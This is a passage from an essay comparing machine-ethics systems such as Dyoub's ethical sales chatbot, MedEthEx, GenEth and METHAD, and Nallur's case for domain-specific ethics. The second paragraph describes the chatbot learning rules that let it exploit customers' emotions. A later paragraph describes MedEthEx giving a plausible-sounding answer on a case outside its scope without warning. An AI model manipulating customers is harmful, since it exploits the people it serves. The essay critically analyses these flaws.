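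Dyoub and colleagues designed the chatbot to follow its company's code of conduct. Such codes require honesty but rarely explain what that means in a particular conversation, so the chatbot learns more detailed rules from examples. A trainer first enters the unsupported claim that a product is a healthy way to lose weight and labels it unethical. From this example alone, the program infers that every answer is unethical. After a second example, an acceptable claim with evidence, it narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.

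From later examples, the system learns that spreading a false belief is unethical. But the fourth example labels as acceptable an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief. Dyoub and colleagues say elsewhere that manipulating customers through fear or sadness is wrong, so the learned rules allow a kind of manipulation that the designers meant to forbid. The mistake is in the labels, which do not distinguish appealing to emotions from exploiting them.

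METHAD covers more of medicine than MedEthEx did. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023) presents it as the first algorithm to advise on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. It uses fuzzy cognitive maps, networks of concepts whose numerical values raise or lower one another through weighted links. The ethical trajectory planner for cars is another numerical system built for one field.

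The Andersons' systems are hard to place in the table. MedEthEx applies a logical rule to numerical inputs. GenEth is generic, but each rule it produces is for one field. This division of labour is attractive because a team can reuse the learning program and interface while ethicists supply new cases.

### The case for starting with one field

Nallur proposes domain-specific ethics as an intermediate step towards machines that behave ethically in general. He argues that people expect different conduct from a self-driving car and a healthcare robot, yet most researchers still picture an ethical machine as one that interprets very general ideas from philosophy. Philosophers do not agree on which theory a machine should follow, and engineers have mostly tested their systems on stock dilemmas such as the trolley problem. For people to trust machines in several fields, someone must first work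 out what ethical behaviour means in each.

He thinks one machine should handle different contexts, rather than a separate machine for every field. It would change its credences in moral theories between contexts but remain consistent within each one. His proposal is therefore mainly about standards, which a generic framework could apply.

The strongest reason to limit an implementation to one domain is that the field often has usable definitions already. Medical ethics, for example, has criteria for an autonomous refusal that MedEthEx could adopt. Genet, which is meant for any situation, represents drunkenness as a percentage, and the designer must decide how to use it. A narrow question also needs a smaller model, which is easier to check completely. MedEthEx has only 18 cases.

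Working in a specific field also gives developers people and documents to test a system against. Of the ten systems in Nallur's comparison, only three had been evaluated with users, and two of those were for care. One was the Andersons' eldercare robot. The other, by Shim and Arkin, mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers, and intervenes when, for example, a patient starts yelling. Its rules came from the medical literature and its interventions from medical guidelines and expert reviews, but nobody has written comparable guidelines for "an agent in any situation".

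But a professional standard can be wrong, and a system that learns from it will repeat the error. Anderson and colleagues note that respect for autonomy entered medical ethics as part of a recent shift away from paternalism. Doctors from before that shift might have labelled the religious patient's refusal "try again", and MedEthEx would have learned their rule just as easily. A company's code is even less trustworthy, because the company has an interest in what its chatbot may say. Dyoub and colleagues recommend ethical chatbots partly because such chatbots can raise profits. A code could forbid false claims about a product without requiring the chatbot to tell customers when they don't need it.

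### Where fields meet

A narrow system also fails when a case involves something its designers left out. Suppose the patient who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds has tuberculosis. MedEthEx's definition of nonmaleficence covers only harm to the patient, so the scores stay the same, and under the rule the doctor should still accept the refusal as final. Doctors would also have to consider the people he might infect. The program gives no warning that the case is outside its scope, and its explanation, that a fully autonomous refusal is decisive, would sound reasonable.

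A generic framework doesn't automatically avoid this mistake. Jeremy would count the people at risk of infection only if the user entered them, and GenEth would need an ethicist to name the feature. Their advantage is that adding the missing people or duty doesn't require a new program. Combining two narrow systems is harder, because their outputs may have no common measure. An ambulance that has to choose a hospital and a route, one of Nallur's examples, needs both medical and driving rules, but a difference of 3 in respect for autonomy does not determine how many metres to leave behind the car in front.

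One of GenEth's driving cases already crosses this boundary. A driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist judges that the car should not take control. The car detects this situation from the destination in its navigation system, so it would also let a nurse speed to the hospital when she is late for work.
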